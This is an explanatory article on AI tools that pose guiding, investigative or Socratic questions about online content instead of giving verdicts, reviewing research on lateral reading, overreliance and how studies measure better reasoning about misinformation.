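# AI-Written Questions and Socratic Chatbots for Reasoning About Online Content

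## Why a tool would ask questions instead of giving a verdict

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text that writes and answers in ordinary language. People use LLMs to judge what they read online, often by asking whether something is true. Some tools built on LLMs instead show the reader questions, summarise what other web pages say, or discuss the reader's reasons, and leave the conclusion to the reader.

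Suppose a reader comes across a confident, well-written article on a subject they know little about. An LLM could give a verdict that the article's main claim is true, false or misleading. It could give an explanation of the evidence on the claim, with or without a verdict. It could show a guiding question, which is any question that directs the reader's thinking about the text. Or it could hold a dialogue, in which each question depends on the reader's last reply. Real tools mix these. For example, a browser extension may show a question and, one click later, an explanation drawn from other websites.

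### One article about wildfires

In June 2023, smoke from Canadian forest fires turned the air over New York City orange. In *Wildfire apocalypse, not*, an opinion piece for The Spectator, Milloy argued that the media had wrongly blamed climate change, since wildfires and smoky air "have always occurred wherever there are forests". Milloy also claimed that Canadian government data show an overall decline in wildfires since 1980. In a University of Waterloo doctoral thesis, *Development and Evaluation of Assistive AI Systems for Assessing News Trustworthiness*, Zhang (2026) uses the article as a worked example of what a careful reader would want to know.

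It is hard to give a verdict on the claim about decline. Zhang's short answer is that Canada has fewer fires, but that the area burned and the number of people displaced have grown. According to *Canadian study warns fewer forest fires are now causing greater destruction*, a summary by the international fire-service association CTIF, a federal study of fire records up to 2024 also found that the total number of fires has fallen, while a small group of very large ones accounts for most of the area burned. Gambrill (2026), in *Note to clients*, reports from the same study that the area burned is still rising nationally, though 13% more slowly than from 1959 to 2015. Before Milloy wrote, Krezek-Hanes, Wang and colleagues (2019) had reported in *Fire-regime changes in Canada over the last half century* that large fires were getting larger.

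*Forest fires*, an opinion piece from the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank, makes the opposite case. It reports that the number of fires fell from just over 12,000 in 1989 to about 5,500 a year from 2017 to 2021, and that the area burned fell from 7.6 million hectares to an average of 2.4 million over the same period. That comparison starts at a peak and ends two summers before the smoke reached New York. The federal study's trend starts in 1959, so it does not directly test a claim about the years since 1980. The trend depends a lot on whether one counts fires or hectares, and on which years one picks.

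Guiding questions come in four kinds, and all of them fit this article. The investigative question below comes from Zhang, and the other three are made-up examples.

| Kind | What it asks about | Example for the wildfire article | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension question | What the text says or will say | According to the author, why did the smoke reach New York? | Illustration |
| Investigative question | Something whose answer lies outside the text, such as the author's record | What should I know about the author of this article, Steve Milloy? | Zhang |
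| Critical question | A possible weakness in the argument | If each fire burns more land, does a fall in the number of fires show that the problem is shrinking? | Illustration |
| Reflective prompt | The reader's own thinking | What would you have to learn about Canadian fires to change your mind about this article? | Illustration |

Each kind of question requires different work from the reader. A reader can answer the comprehension question correctly (the wind shifted) and still believe everything in the piece. The critical question takes some thought but no searching, while the investigative question helps only readers who will look something up or have a program do it. The reflective prompt has no correct answer, so it is hard for a tool to detect whether the prompt has helped.

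Zhang's list for the article has ten investigative questions, sorted by how much a reader needs the answer. Five are essential, including questions about the publisher's leanings, the author's background, what research has found about climate change and fire, and what the US Environmental Protection Agency is. Readers sometimes lack the background to understand an article, which they need before they can doubt it.

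### Lateral reading

Investigative questions of this sort copy a habit of professional fact-checkers called lateral reading, which means judging a page by leaving it to check what other sources say about its author, publisher and claims. Wineburg and McGrew (2017) described the habit in *Lateral Reading* after watching ten fact-checkers, ten historians with doctorates and 25 first-year Stanford students evaluate live websites.

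In one task, participants compared two web pages about school bullying, one from the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members, and the other from the American College of Pediatricians, a group of perhaps 200 to 500 that broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Both sites have an official-looking logo and a motto. The researchers gave two points for a specific and correct description of each organisation, one for a vague description and none for a wrong one. For describing the College, every fact-checker scored 2, while the historians averaged 0.7 and the students 0.16. Most of the students thought the College was more reliable than the Academy.

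The groups differed in where they looked. Historians and students tended to stay on the site and weigh its appearance and wording, which Wineburg and McGrew call reading vertically. One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the College's landing page, then typed the organisation's name into Google. He returned to the article on bullying after a minute and twenty seconds, by which time he knew who had published it.

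The same approach works on the wildfire article. The Spectator introduces Milloy as a senior legal fellow at the Energy and Environment Legal Institute and publisher of JunkScience.com, and a reader who stays on the page learns little more about either. Zhang's answers, gathered from other sites, describe the institute as a right-of-centre advocacy group with funding from coal companies, and say that Milloy has long-standing financial ties to oil companies and denies the scientific consensus on climate change. Zhang concedes that readers will use this information differently, and that someone who shares Milloy's scepticism may trust the piece more because of it. Knowing the source helps a reader decide how carefully to check the claim about what happened to Canadian fires after 1980, but the reader still has to check it.

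Fact-checkers do this for a living, so their success does not show that everyone else can learn it quickly. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* describes a randomised trial with 2,666 adults in Germany, in which brief training in lateral reading made people slightly better at telling true from false. Two weeks later, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between the trained group and the control group. Zhang also recounts a finding by Aslett and colleagues that asking people to search while they judged false or misleading news could make them believe it more, particularly when they copied distinctive wording from the article into the search box and landed on unreliable pages that seemed to agree with it. This is one of the better arguments for having a tool supply the question. Searching "What does research say about wildfires and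 climate change?" leads to different pages than searching for Milloy's own phrases would.

### Fetching the answers

A tool that asks an investigative question can also look for the answer. The usual technique is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes its answer from documents fetched for the purpose. It takes three steps:

1. The program turns the question, or the article itself, into search queries and runs them against the web or a fixed collection of documents.
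2. It ranks what comes back and hands the most relevant passages to the LLM along with the question.
3. The LLM writes an answer from those passages, usually with a citation for each statement, so that the reader can open the source.

Zhang's model answer to the claim about declining fires is that the number of fires may have fallen, but the area burned and the number of people displaced have risen. This one-sentence explanation links to a Canadian Broadcasting Corporation page for support and gives no verdict.

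The second step carries a risk that better writing can't remove. If the search had returned only the Fraser Institute's piece, a faithful summary would also have said that the area burned was falling. Readers can notice this if the summary cites its sources. Users of the social network X can ask its built-in assistant, Grok, whether a post is true. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, sampled 47,899 such requests from January and February 2026 and found that only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Most of the rest referred to unnamed reports or searches.

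### Socratic questions

Dialogue tools are modeled on Socrates. *Iffy-Or-Not* (Lim, Kim and Perrault, 2025) describes his method as questioning a partner until the partner's answers contradicted each other. Teachers and chatbot designers use a gentler version, in which one party mainly asks about the other's meanings, assumptions, evidence and implications, and doesn't have to expose a contradiction.

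Teachers of critical thinking commonly sort Socratic questions into five types: clarification, assumptions, evidence, implications and other viewpoints. To illustrate, suppose a reader finishes the wildfire article convinced that climate change has nothing to do with the fires. A tool could ask for clarification of whether "declining" means fewer fires or less forest burned. It could then ask whether the reader is assuming that fewer fires do less damage. It could probe the evidence by asking where the figure comes from and whether the reader has seen the data. It could raise implications by asking what a real decline would prove about the climate, given that better fire prevention could also produce one. Finally, it could ask how a fire manager who has watched the largest fires grow would describe the same records.

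Several of these questions could also appear beside the article as critical questions. Critical questions test the author's argument and are the same for every reader, whereas a Socratic chatbot asks about the reader's own reasons and chooses the next question based on the last answer. This makes the dialogue more personal, but also dependent on the reader having something to say.

### The case for withholding a verdict

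Designers worry most about overreliance, which means accepting a tool's output when the evidence or one's own judgement should have led one to reject it. Lim and colleagues made it an explicit rule that their browser extension, Iffy-Or-Not, should avoid judging truth and help users reach their own conclusions. They cite an earlier study in which people tended to adopt an AI's credibility labels on social media posts even when the label was wrong and their own judgement had been right. Explaining the AI's output does not reliably help. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who checked AI-generated answers against a source document relied more on those answers when an LLM explained them, and were worse at catching the wrong ones. Showing relevant passages from the document worked better.

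The strength of this argument depends on how often the tool errs. Relying on a verdict that is right and fits the evidence is by definition not overreliance, and the models of late 2026 are considerably stronger than those used in most of these experiments. Better models should therefore make overreliance rarer. They may also make the remaining errors harder to catch, because people have less reason to check a tool that is nearly always right. Better models alone won't fix this, because it depends on readers' habits.

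The next argument is that many things people want checked are neither true nor false. Zhang treats a news article as a set of claims, quotations and choices about what to stress or leave out, so it can mislead even when each sentence is accurate. Single posts raise the same difficulty. In Wack and Warren's study, an LLM classed Grok's verdict as mixed for 20% of the posts it answered, though the two people who checked a sample used "mixed" less often. Wack and Warren also report that, on 188 posts, an earlier version, Grok-3, agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 59.3% of the time. If professionals differ that often, some apparent machine errors are probably due to the difficulty of the question.

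This is a strong objection to one-word verdicts but a much weaker one to explanations. For example, a tool can explain in one sentence that there were fewer fires but more area burned, without asking the reader a question.

Another hope is that readers will learn something they can use without the tool. Zhang uses the psychologist Ralph Hertwig's distinction between a nudge, which changes what people attend to now, and a boost, which builds a skill for later. Verdicts do not seem to build such a skill. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) had 67 people judge whether pairs of news headlines and images were real, then discuss each pair with a chatbot. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and used evidence from web searches to persuade anyone who had judged wrongly. People did 21% better with its help, but by the fourth week, working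 alone on new items, they did 15.3% worse than at the start.

That result is evidence against persuasion as a way of teaching, but it does not show that questions teach better, because Rani and colleagues did not test a chatbot that asked questions. The German trial is also a reason for caution, since direct instruction in lateral reading left no measurable advantage after two weeks. Zhang acknowledges that a finished report does most of the searching for the reader, and that the thesis measures the quality of the help but does not test whether anyone learns the skill.

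### The case against

A designer who withholds a verdict gives up a method that often works, and questions lack a comparable record. Wack and Warren summarise experiments in which corrections reduced belief in false claims and warning labels reduced both belief and sharing. Early studies raised the fear that corrections backfire on people who hold the opposite view, but Zhang notes that later reviews found them beneficial overall, though unevenly.

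Many readers want a verdict. *@Grok Is This True?* counted 1,671,841 English-language requests for a fact-check from Grok and another assistant, Perplexity, on X between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two. Some of these users aren't looking for an answer. In Wack and Warren's later sample, an LLM classed about a quarter of the requests as rhetorical or as containing no question, and some users tag Grok only to mock whoever wrote the post. Even so, hundreds of thousands of people asking "is this true?" would presumably be annoyed to get a question back, and some people who tried Iffy-Or-Not disliked it for roughly that reason.

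Questions also take time and may not make people's answers more accurate. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) asked 98 people to judge 40 factual claims, with optional advice in one of eight styles. People took 18.3 seconds longer per claim with Socratic questions than with plainly stated evidence. The plain evidence made their answers significantly more accurate and the questions did not, although every style made people more confident. The researchers call the study exploratory because they wrote the advice by hand and used only five claims for each style, so the sizes of the differences deserve little weight.

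One of their examples shows what probably went wrong. For the false claim that Phil Knight created ASICS, the advice was to ask how Nike and ASICS are connected. That question is little help to anyone who doesn't know that Knight co-founded Nike, and Sabouri and colleagues report that people kept their opinions when they could not answer. The comparison was therefore partly between receiving the key fact and not receiving it, so it is a fair test of a question given alone but a poor test of one that comes with an answer from other sources.

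People can also doubt posts that are true. Wack and Warren found that when Grok gave a clear true or false verdict on a post, it rated the post true 51.4% of the time, so people who doubted a post were about as likely to be doubting something accurate as something false. A verdict can show them that a post is accurate, but a critical question about a true claim gives them another reason to disbelieve it unless the answer is readily available.

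A question can also carry the designer's opinion. Zhang's instructions to the thesis's question writers tell them to avoid wording such as "Why is this article wrong about climate change?" and to ask what scientific sources say. Neutral wording helps, but someone still chooses which questions to ask. A reader who is asked who funds the author of one article, but not the next, will draw a conclusion from that.

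## How studies measure better reasoning

Researchers who test these tools often report that people "thought more critically", but that phrase can refer to at least seven different outcomes. A tool can improve one of them without changing the others.

| Outcome | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Discernment | Whether people tell true items from false ones | Why they believe an item, and whether they would check it outside the test |
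| Belief change | Whether people moved towards or away from a claim | Whether they would give up a true claim just as easily |
| Recall and comprehension | Whether people understood the text and remember it | Whether they noticed that the text was wrong |
| Quality of written arguments | Whether people can give reasons and answer objections | Whether the reasons were their own or the tool's |
| Search behaviour | Whether people left the page, and what they opened | Whether they drew the right conclusion from it |
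| Self-reported reflection | How people experienced the tool | Whether their thinking changed |
| Scored transcripts | What happened in a dialogue | Whether the person could do the same alone |

Belief change is easy to mistake for better reasoning. *Susceptibility to digital health misinformation* (2026), a research review, warns that people's ratings of false claims can reflect what they have already heard, or long-held attitudes, as much as their ability to evaluate a claim. Studies can address this by including true claims of the same kind. In *Rejecting conspiracies doesn't necessarily mean that you're smart* (2026), people rated both verified and unverified conspiracies, so someone who dismissed them all got no credit for good judgement.

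### Discernment and scepticism

Discernment is the share of true items a person believes minus the share of false items they believe. Suppose a reader judges 10 true and 10 false headlines and at first believes 8 of the true ones and 5 of the false ones. The reader's discernment is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The table shows how two imaginary tools might affect the reader's judgments.

| | True headlines believed | False headlines believed | Discernment | Correct out of 20 |
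|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8 | 5 | 0.3 | 13 |
| After tool A | 5 | 2 | 0.3 | 13 |
| After tool B | 8 | 2 | 0.6 | 16 |

Both tools reduce the number of false headlines the reader believes from five to two, so a study that used only false headlines would rate them as equally good. But tool A has only made the reader more sceptical, since they now also reject three more true headlines. Tool B has helped them tell true headlines from false ones.

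For this reason, Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, recommend discernment as the main outcome. They add that true news is far more common than false news, so a tool that raises doubt about both equally can do more harm than good. For example, in a feed of 90 true and 10 false headlines, the imaginary reader would misjudge 23 headlines before using either tool (rejecting 18 true ones and believing 5 false ones), 47 after using tool A, and 20 after using tool B.

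Guay and colleagues also want researchers to report belief in true and false items separately, because people who believe more of everything can get the same discernment score as people who believe less of everything. The score gives equal weight to rejecting a true item and believing a false one. Researchers who disagree with that should choose other weights and commit to them before they run the study.

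Some real interventions resemble Tool A. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, ran survey experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong to test whether fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation also make people doubt accurate information. They found that scepticism rose.

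Most people in such studies are already sceptical. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 articles with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. People told true news from false news fairly well, and they were better at rejecting false items than at accepting true ones. The typical participant is therefore less gullible than the imaginary reader, who wrongly believes five false headlines and wrongly rejects only two true ones. The typical participant has more to gain from accepting true news, and a tool that only points out weaknesses is unlikely to help with that.

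### Separating ability from caution

Signal detection theory gives a more precise way to separate ability from caution. In *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, Gawronski, Nahon and Ng use it to distinguish three reasons why people accept false information. They may be unable to tell true from false, they may accept claims too readily in general, or they may hold claims that suit their existing views to a lower standard (myside bias).

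Studies usually measure ability with d′ ("d-prime"). They convert the share of true items and the share of false items that a person believes into z-scores (positions on a standard bell curve), then subtract the false-item score from the true-item score. They usually measure caution with c, the average of the two z-scores with the sign reversed, so a higher value means more reluctance to believe. The imaginary reader starts with a d′ of 0.84 and a c of −0.42. Tool A leaves d′ at 0.84 and raises c to 0.42, while tool B doubles d′ to 1.68 and raises c to zero.

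Simple subtraction gives the right answer here, but it can fail when people rate headlines on a scale. *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2023) modelled people who rate headlines from 1 to 7 and whose ability to tell true from false never changes. Their average rating for true headlines was 0.997 points higher than for false ones when they used the whole scale, and 2.180 points higher when they mostly chose 1 or 7. A tool that only made people choose more extreme ratings would appear to double their discernment.

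Higham and colleagues recommend a measure called the area under the curve, which depends on how people rank the items, not on how far apart their ratings are. It equals the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The measure varied by only 0.019 across Higham and colleagues' models.

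They then reanalysed an experiment on Bad News, a game in which players use the tricks of fake news to learn to recognise them. The original researchers had found that ratings of false posts fell more than ratings of true posts, and concluded that discernment improved. By Higham and colleagues' measure, discernment barely rose, from 0.82 to 0.83, while players became clearly more cautious. Only two of the nine posts in the experiment were true, so it provides little evidence about how people treat accurate news.

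Researchers still disagree about how far this criticism extends. The game is a form of inoculation, or "prebunking", which warns people about misleading techniques in advance. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that games and videos improved discrimination without making people more sceptical overall. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, which pooled 30 experiments with 30,530 people, reports instead that inoculation and media literacy training made people more sceptical but no better at telling true from false. Both analyses used signal detection theory, so the conflict can't be explained by one using subtraction and the other a better measure. They may have included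 different experiments and interventions. In the 30-experiment analysis, paying people did improve discrimination, which suggests that some of their errors came from a lack of effort.

Studies need to test for myside bias separately, because a chatbot could raise a reader's average discernment while making them harsher only on articles they already disliked. To detect this, a study needs both true and false items among those that suit the reader's views and among those that don't. The results also depend on whether researchers ask people if an item is true or if they would share it. Gawronski and colleagues describe an American study in which people judged the truth of political information quite accurately but were about as willing to share false items as true ones. Better questions about evidence may do little for someone who already knows that a post is false and wants to share it anyway.

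### Self-reports

Many studies of AI tools ask people whether they reflected more. This is easy to do and a reasonable way to learn whether a tool is annoying, but people are poor judges of their own performance. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge the fat content of meals with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. People caught the AI's errors more often when it showed similar meals as examples, but they preferred and trusted it more when it listed ingredients.

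The same gap appears in questionnaires about AI skills. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three studies with 2,765 people and found a correlation of only 0.055 between how much people thought they knew about AI and their test scores. All three studies came from one research programme, and they measured knowledge of AI, not judgement of news. Still, the results don't support using self-ratings in place of a test.

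In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2025) had somewhat more success with a 13-item questionnaire on whether people verify what an AI tells them, try to understand how it works and reflect on its effects. Its scores explained about 6% of the variation in how accurately people judged a GPT-powered chatbot's claims. This association is real but far too weak to show how well a particular person reasons.

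Questionnaire scores predicted 9% of the variation in how deeply people said they had reflected in a short essay, and 3% of the variation in how deeply GPT-4o judged that they had. This may be because the questionnaire and the first measure both relied on people describing themselves, though Lau and colleagues found little sign that high scorers were just trying to look good.

Self-reports can also miss an improvement. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a workshop changed how students worked with an LLM on a science task more clearly than it changed their self-reports, and their self-ratings did not predict how well they did.

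Records of what people do are usually better evidence, if they capture the relevant behavior. Lau and colleagues found that high scorers did especially well on claims where the chatbot had given no useful link, and inferred that these people had looked elsewhere. The high scorers could also have known the answers already. A log of searches would help settle this and show whether people read laterally or just opened the first result.

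### Scored transcripts

Researchers increasingly use LLMs to score transcripts of Socratic dialogues. An LLM can apply the same instructions to thousands of conversations, which few research teams could afford to pay people to score. Lau and colleagues checked GPT-4o's essay scores by having Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, score the same essays, and the two sets of scores agreed well (0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement). But models can share a bias, such as a preference for long and fluent answers, so having people score a sample is a stronger check. More capable models should make fewer scoring mistakes, but they still have only the transcript, and a person's thoughtful answer may have come from the chatbot's suggestion.

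The month-long experiment by Rani and colleagues with a persuasive GPT-4o chatbot that often asked questions shows how hard these scores are to interpret. An LLM sorted the conversations by which of 21 strategies the chatbot had used. Guiding questions correlated with worse detection of fake items during the conversation and better detection afterwards, when people worked alone (a correlation of 0.29). But guiding questions correlated even more strongly (0.46) with how well people did before they talked to the chatbot in each session. The questions may not have taught people anything, because the chatbot may have asked more of them when people were already good at the task. The 0.29 correlation was also one of many that the researchers tested, and it only just reached statistical significance.

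Rani and colleagues also counted key phrases, treating "I think" and "maybe" as signs of independent thinking and "you're right" as a sign of agreement. A reply such as "I think you're right" would presumably count as both.

### Performance with the tool and without it

A person's score while using a tool combines their own ability with the tool's. Rani and colleagues removed six items that their chatbot had misclassified in advance, so it had the right answer for all 49 that remained. Someone who copied it every time would have scored close to 100% without reasoning. Measuring people this way is fine if they will always have the tool and it is nearly always right, which stronger models make more plausible, but the score is very weak evidence of what they have learned.

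To measure what people learn from using an AI tool, researchers have to test them without it. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on skill, describes a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers. AI improved junior lawyers' drafting more than senior lawyers', but on a later task without AI, the juniors showed no average gain and the gains were mostly among the seniors.

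In weeks 0, 2 and 4, Rani and colleagues tested people without the chatbot at the start of each session and again right after they had used it. The 15.3-point fall in unaided accuracy comes from the second test. On the first, accuracy fell by 6.8 points over the month, which was not statistically significant. Some of the larger fall may therefore be due to tiredness, or to a habit of relying on the chatbot that wore off between sessions. Nearly all of the 15.3-point fall was on fake items, while accuracy on real ones held steady, so people had become more gullible. Of the 67 people, 18 moved from doubting the chatbot to crediting it with teaching them, even as the group's unaided accuracy declined. Because no group did the same tasks without AI, the study can't show that the chatbot caused the decline.

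A delayed test shows whether an effect lasts beyond the session. A transfer test uses new topics to show whether people have learned a skill or only remembered an answer. Suppose a chatbot has taught someone that Canada has fewer fires but more burned land. If they reject Milloy's claim a month later, they have remembered a fact. If they also ask what is being counted when an article says that burglaries or hurricanes are declining, they have probably learned a way of reasoning. The strictest test is delayed, covers a new topic, and gives no hint that the earlier lesson is relevant.

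### Simulated students

Some developers test a tutor on a simulated student, a language model playing the learner. They can run thousands of conversations overnight to check whether the tutor gives away answers, gets stuck in a loop or mishandles a rude reply. This is a sensible way to compare two versions of a tutor before trying either with people.

Testing a chatbot on a model that plays a reader can't establish that people learn. The model usually knows the material already, and may appear to learn it because the conversation seems to call for progress. It doesn't get bored, take offence or close the window. Unless someone retrains it or saves the conversation, it remembers nothing afterwards, so a delayed test would be meaningless. A stronger model might imitate a confused reader more convincingly, but researchers would still have to compare its mistakes and improvement with those of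 real readers.

### Small studies and comparison groups

Tests with real people are often small. Many use a within-subjects design, in which each person tries two versions of a tool. This keeps differences between people from affecting the comparison, so the study needs fewer participants. With 24 people, such a study has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations.

That is a fairly large effect for headlines. Suppose people judge 10 true and 10 false headlines with each version, and have the same underlying tendencies as the imaginary reader. By chance alone, the difference between a person's two discernment scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.29. The study could reliably detect an average gain of about 0.17 or more, but would usually miss a gain of 0.05. It would easily detect tool B's effect, but a finding of "no significant difference" would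 not rule out a modest benefit.

Within-subjects studies also suffer from carry-over. Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *It makes you think*, tested short critiques shown beside an AI's suggestions for drawing up a shortlist. They worried that people who had seen the critiques would stay critical once the critiques were gone, which would hide the effect. Showing everyone the plain version first would have made the effect of the critiques hard to separate from the effect of practice, so they used two separate groups of 12 people. In interviews, people described thinking more critically, but the questionnaires and counts of behaviour showed no significant effect. With groups that small, the study was likely to detect only a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations or more, so it is weak evidence for or against an effect.

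The meaning of a positive result depends on the comparison group. Suppose people who discuss wildfire articles with a Socratic chatbot become better at judging them. If the other group got no help, the gain could come from the questions, the facts the chatbot mentioned or the extra time spent on the subject. Comparing the Socratic chatbot with a plain one tests whether it is better than what many people already use, and comparing it with a search engine tests whether it is better than looking things up yourself. To find out whether the questions matter, researchers have to give the other group the same facts without the questions, and about as much time to think about them.

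## Questions shown beside a text

The simplest of these tools shows questions while someone reads, and the reader can answer them silently or not at all. Designers can add such questions to almost any page, but people may not read them, and reading them may not change how people think.

### Questions the text answers

Authors often put questions in their prose, as titles, subheadings or openings. Cui, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *How to Engage Your Readers?*, wanted a program that could add such questions to any text. They first collected about 10,500 questions from 621 textbook chapters and 1,501 research articles into a dataset called GuidingQ. They then used a late-2023 version of GPT-3.5 to sort the questions into five roles. When they checked 116 questions by hand, the model had assigned the right role to about 79% of them. The examples below are made up to fit the wildfire article.

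| Role | What the question does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arouse interest | Serves as the title | Is Canada burning more than it used to? |
| Frame purpose | Sets out, near the start, what the text will cover | Why did the smoke reach New York, and is climate change to blame? |
| Organise discourse | Acts as a subheading | What do the government's fire records show? |
| Establish claim | Introduces a point that the author makes at once | Has this happened before? Yes, wherever there are forests. |
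| Provoke thought | Leaves the reader with something the text does not answer | How much should a country spend to prevent its largest fires? |

All of these except the thought-provoking questions are comprehension questions, because the text answers them. A question that establishes a claim is also partly persuasive, since the author asks it only to give their preferred answer. A program that learns from authors will presumably learn to write persuasive questions too.

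Cui and colleagues split the work into three tasks:

1. **Where to ask.** The program picks the sentence after which a question belongs.
2. **What to ask about.** It picks keywords from the answer.
3. **How to word it.** It writes the question.

To make training data, the researchers deleted the authors' questions, then trained versions of Flan-T5, an open model from 2022, to put them back. A deleted sentence can leave an awkward gap, and a model could learn to look for gaps instead of good places for questions. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 smooth over the gaps and also deleted some ordinary sentences as decoys. For textbooks, the best method was to generate all of a chapter's questions and their roles together, so that later questions could build on earlier ones. Larger models came much closer than smaller ones to the authors' questions in textbooks, but hardly any closer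 in research articles.

The first task, choosing where to place a question, was hard to score. A text has no single right place for a question, and a program's question usually differs from the author's, so it may belong somewhere else. Cui and colleagues therefore measured how hard each sentence was for a language model to predict from the three sentences before it. In textbooks, the authors' questions were harder to predict than the sentences around them, perhaps because a break in the prose catches the reader's attention. None of the trained models reproduced this pattern, though they did match the authors' pattern in research articles, where a question tends to follow predictably from the discussion before it. Cui and colleagues left GPT-4 out of this comparison because its placements changed too much with its instructions and settings.

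Models from late 2026 would probably do better at this, but the best position also depends on the reader. In interviews, five people said they had trouble getting into an article and wanted easy questions at the start, then harder ones once they knew the subject.

Cui and colleagues then tested the questions on 45 people with good English. Each person had 20 minutes to read a slightly adapted textbook chapter, with either no questions, the authors' questions or the program's questions beside it. They then wrote a summary of at least 100 words without looking back, and GPT-4 scored it from 1 to 5.

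| | No questions | Authors' questions | Program's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of summary | 2.38 | 3.28 | 3.14 |
| Consistency with the chapter | 2.52 | 3.23 | 3.28 |
| Informativeness | 2.31 | 2.99 | 2.98 |
| Length of summary (words) | 117 | 123 | 146 |
| Reading speed (words per second) | 1.39 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The program's questions helped about as much as the authors' questions. Longer summaries don't explain the higher scores, because people who saw the authors' questions wrote only six words more than people who saw none. Slower reading might explain them, since people with questions spent about 40% longer on each word and the study had no group that read just as slowly without questions. Each group also had only 15 people, and the published margins of error describe how much GPT-4's scores varied between runs, not how much people varied.

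The study tested memory and understanding, which are sensible goals for a textbook, but not whether people could judge if a text was true.

### Questions drawn from other readers' comments

People seldom challenge an article when they ask a chatbot their own questions. In *Towards Designing a Question-Answering Chatbot for Online News*, Hoque, Mahfuz and colleagues (2024) asked 124 people to read three news articles each and write questions. Most asked for facts, explanations or opinions. Readers who thought an article was poor also wrote less critical questions for a chatbot than for the article's authors.

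On social media, other people have often raised objections already, in the comments. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CoNewsReader*, built a tool that turns these into critical questions. It runs on Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023, and works in four steps:

1. The model sorts the direct replies to a post by type. Some add information, some analyse the news or relate it to personal experience, and some doubt the post or raise a new angle. Others are jokes, insults, adverts or nonsense.
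2. From the post and the informative comments, it writes a list of main points, each linked to the comments behind it.
3. The reader can filter the comments by type, or by whether their attitude is positive, neutral or negative.
4. From the comments that doubt the post or raise a new angle, the model picks out keywords and writes critical questions about each.

The comments seem to improve the questions. Two experienced social media readers rated questions written with the help of comments at 3.6 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.05 for questions written from the post alone.

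Yuan and colleagues tested the tool on 24 students at a Chinese university, all of whom regularly read comments. Each student read two English-language posts with CoNewsReader and two on a plain page that looked like Twitter. The posts were about policy, gender, health and religion. For each post, students read for eight minutes, then had four minutes to write down what they had understood and what they thought of it. Two researchers scored the writing without knowing which tool the student had used.

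| Score (1–5) | Plain page | CoNewsReader |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 2.81 | 3.44 |
| Consistency with the news | 2.97 | 3.70 |
| Focus | 2.97 | 3.46 |
| Diversity of angles | 2.94 | 3.48 |
| Logic | 2.98 | 3.58 |
| Support for their views | 2.90 | 3.28 |

All six differences were statistically significant. Students spent about as long reading in both conditions, so extra time can't explain the gains, though it might in the textbook study. They also found the task less demanding with the tool.

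The questions' contribution is much harder to determine because the plain page also lacked the summary and filters, so any of the three could have produced the improvement. The summary is an obvious explanation for the better understanding, and 15 students said the main points helped them focus on relevant information. Some of the new angles in their writing may have come directly from comments that the filter made easier to find.

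The scores also measured how well students argued, not whether they reached the right conclusion, so a focused, logical and well-supported defence of a false post could score well. Students' confidence in their work rose from 4.17 to 5.08 out of 7. A few said they felt surer because other commenters agreed with them, although those commenters could have been wrong.

Questions built from objections can also inherit the objectors' assumptions. One student used CoNewsReader to read about a policy that let transgender people use the gym locker room matching their gender identity. The tool displayed a question about how the policy could ensure the safety and comfort of all patrons. He began to consider alternatives, such as an additional locker room, and said he felt less emotional and better able to weigh the arguments. But the question reflects the critics' concern about danger, and one from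 the policy's supporters would have had a different focus. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that biased comments can lead to biased questions. A better model could draw on a wider range of comments, but not on views that nobody had posted.

Nine students complained that CoNewsReader didn't answer its own questions. Other tools pair each question with an answer from the web.

### Prompts about the reader's own thinking

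Reflective prompts don't have to be tailored to a text, so a tool can use much the same wording for any subject. Singh, Guan and Rieh (2025) tried such prompts on students using Perplexity, which answers questions with links to its sources. *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts* calls them "metacognitive", meaning concerned with one's own thinking.

Forty students at the University of Texas at Austin had 25 minutes to research how AI is affecting education and take notes for an imaginary essay. Half of them also received prompts. A researcher watched their screens over Zoom and sent the prompts by hand, at least two or three minutes apart, but the students thought the prompts came from the system.

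| Prompt | When it appeared | What it asked students to do |
|---|---|---|
| Orienting | At the start | Decide what they wanted from Perplexity's answers |
| Monitoring | Just after an answer | Compare the answer with what they had expected |
| Comprehension | Usually during a pause | Look for anything they didn't fully understand |
| Broadening perspectives | When they were focusing on one viewpoint | Look for perspectives they were missing |
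| Consolidation | Near the end | Summarise what they had learned |

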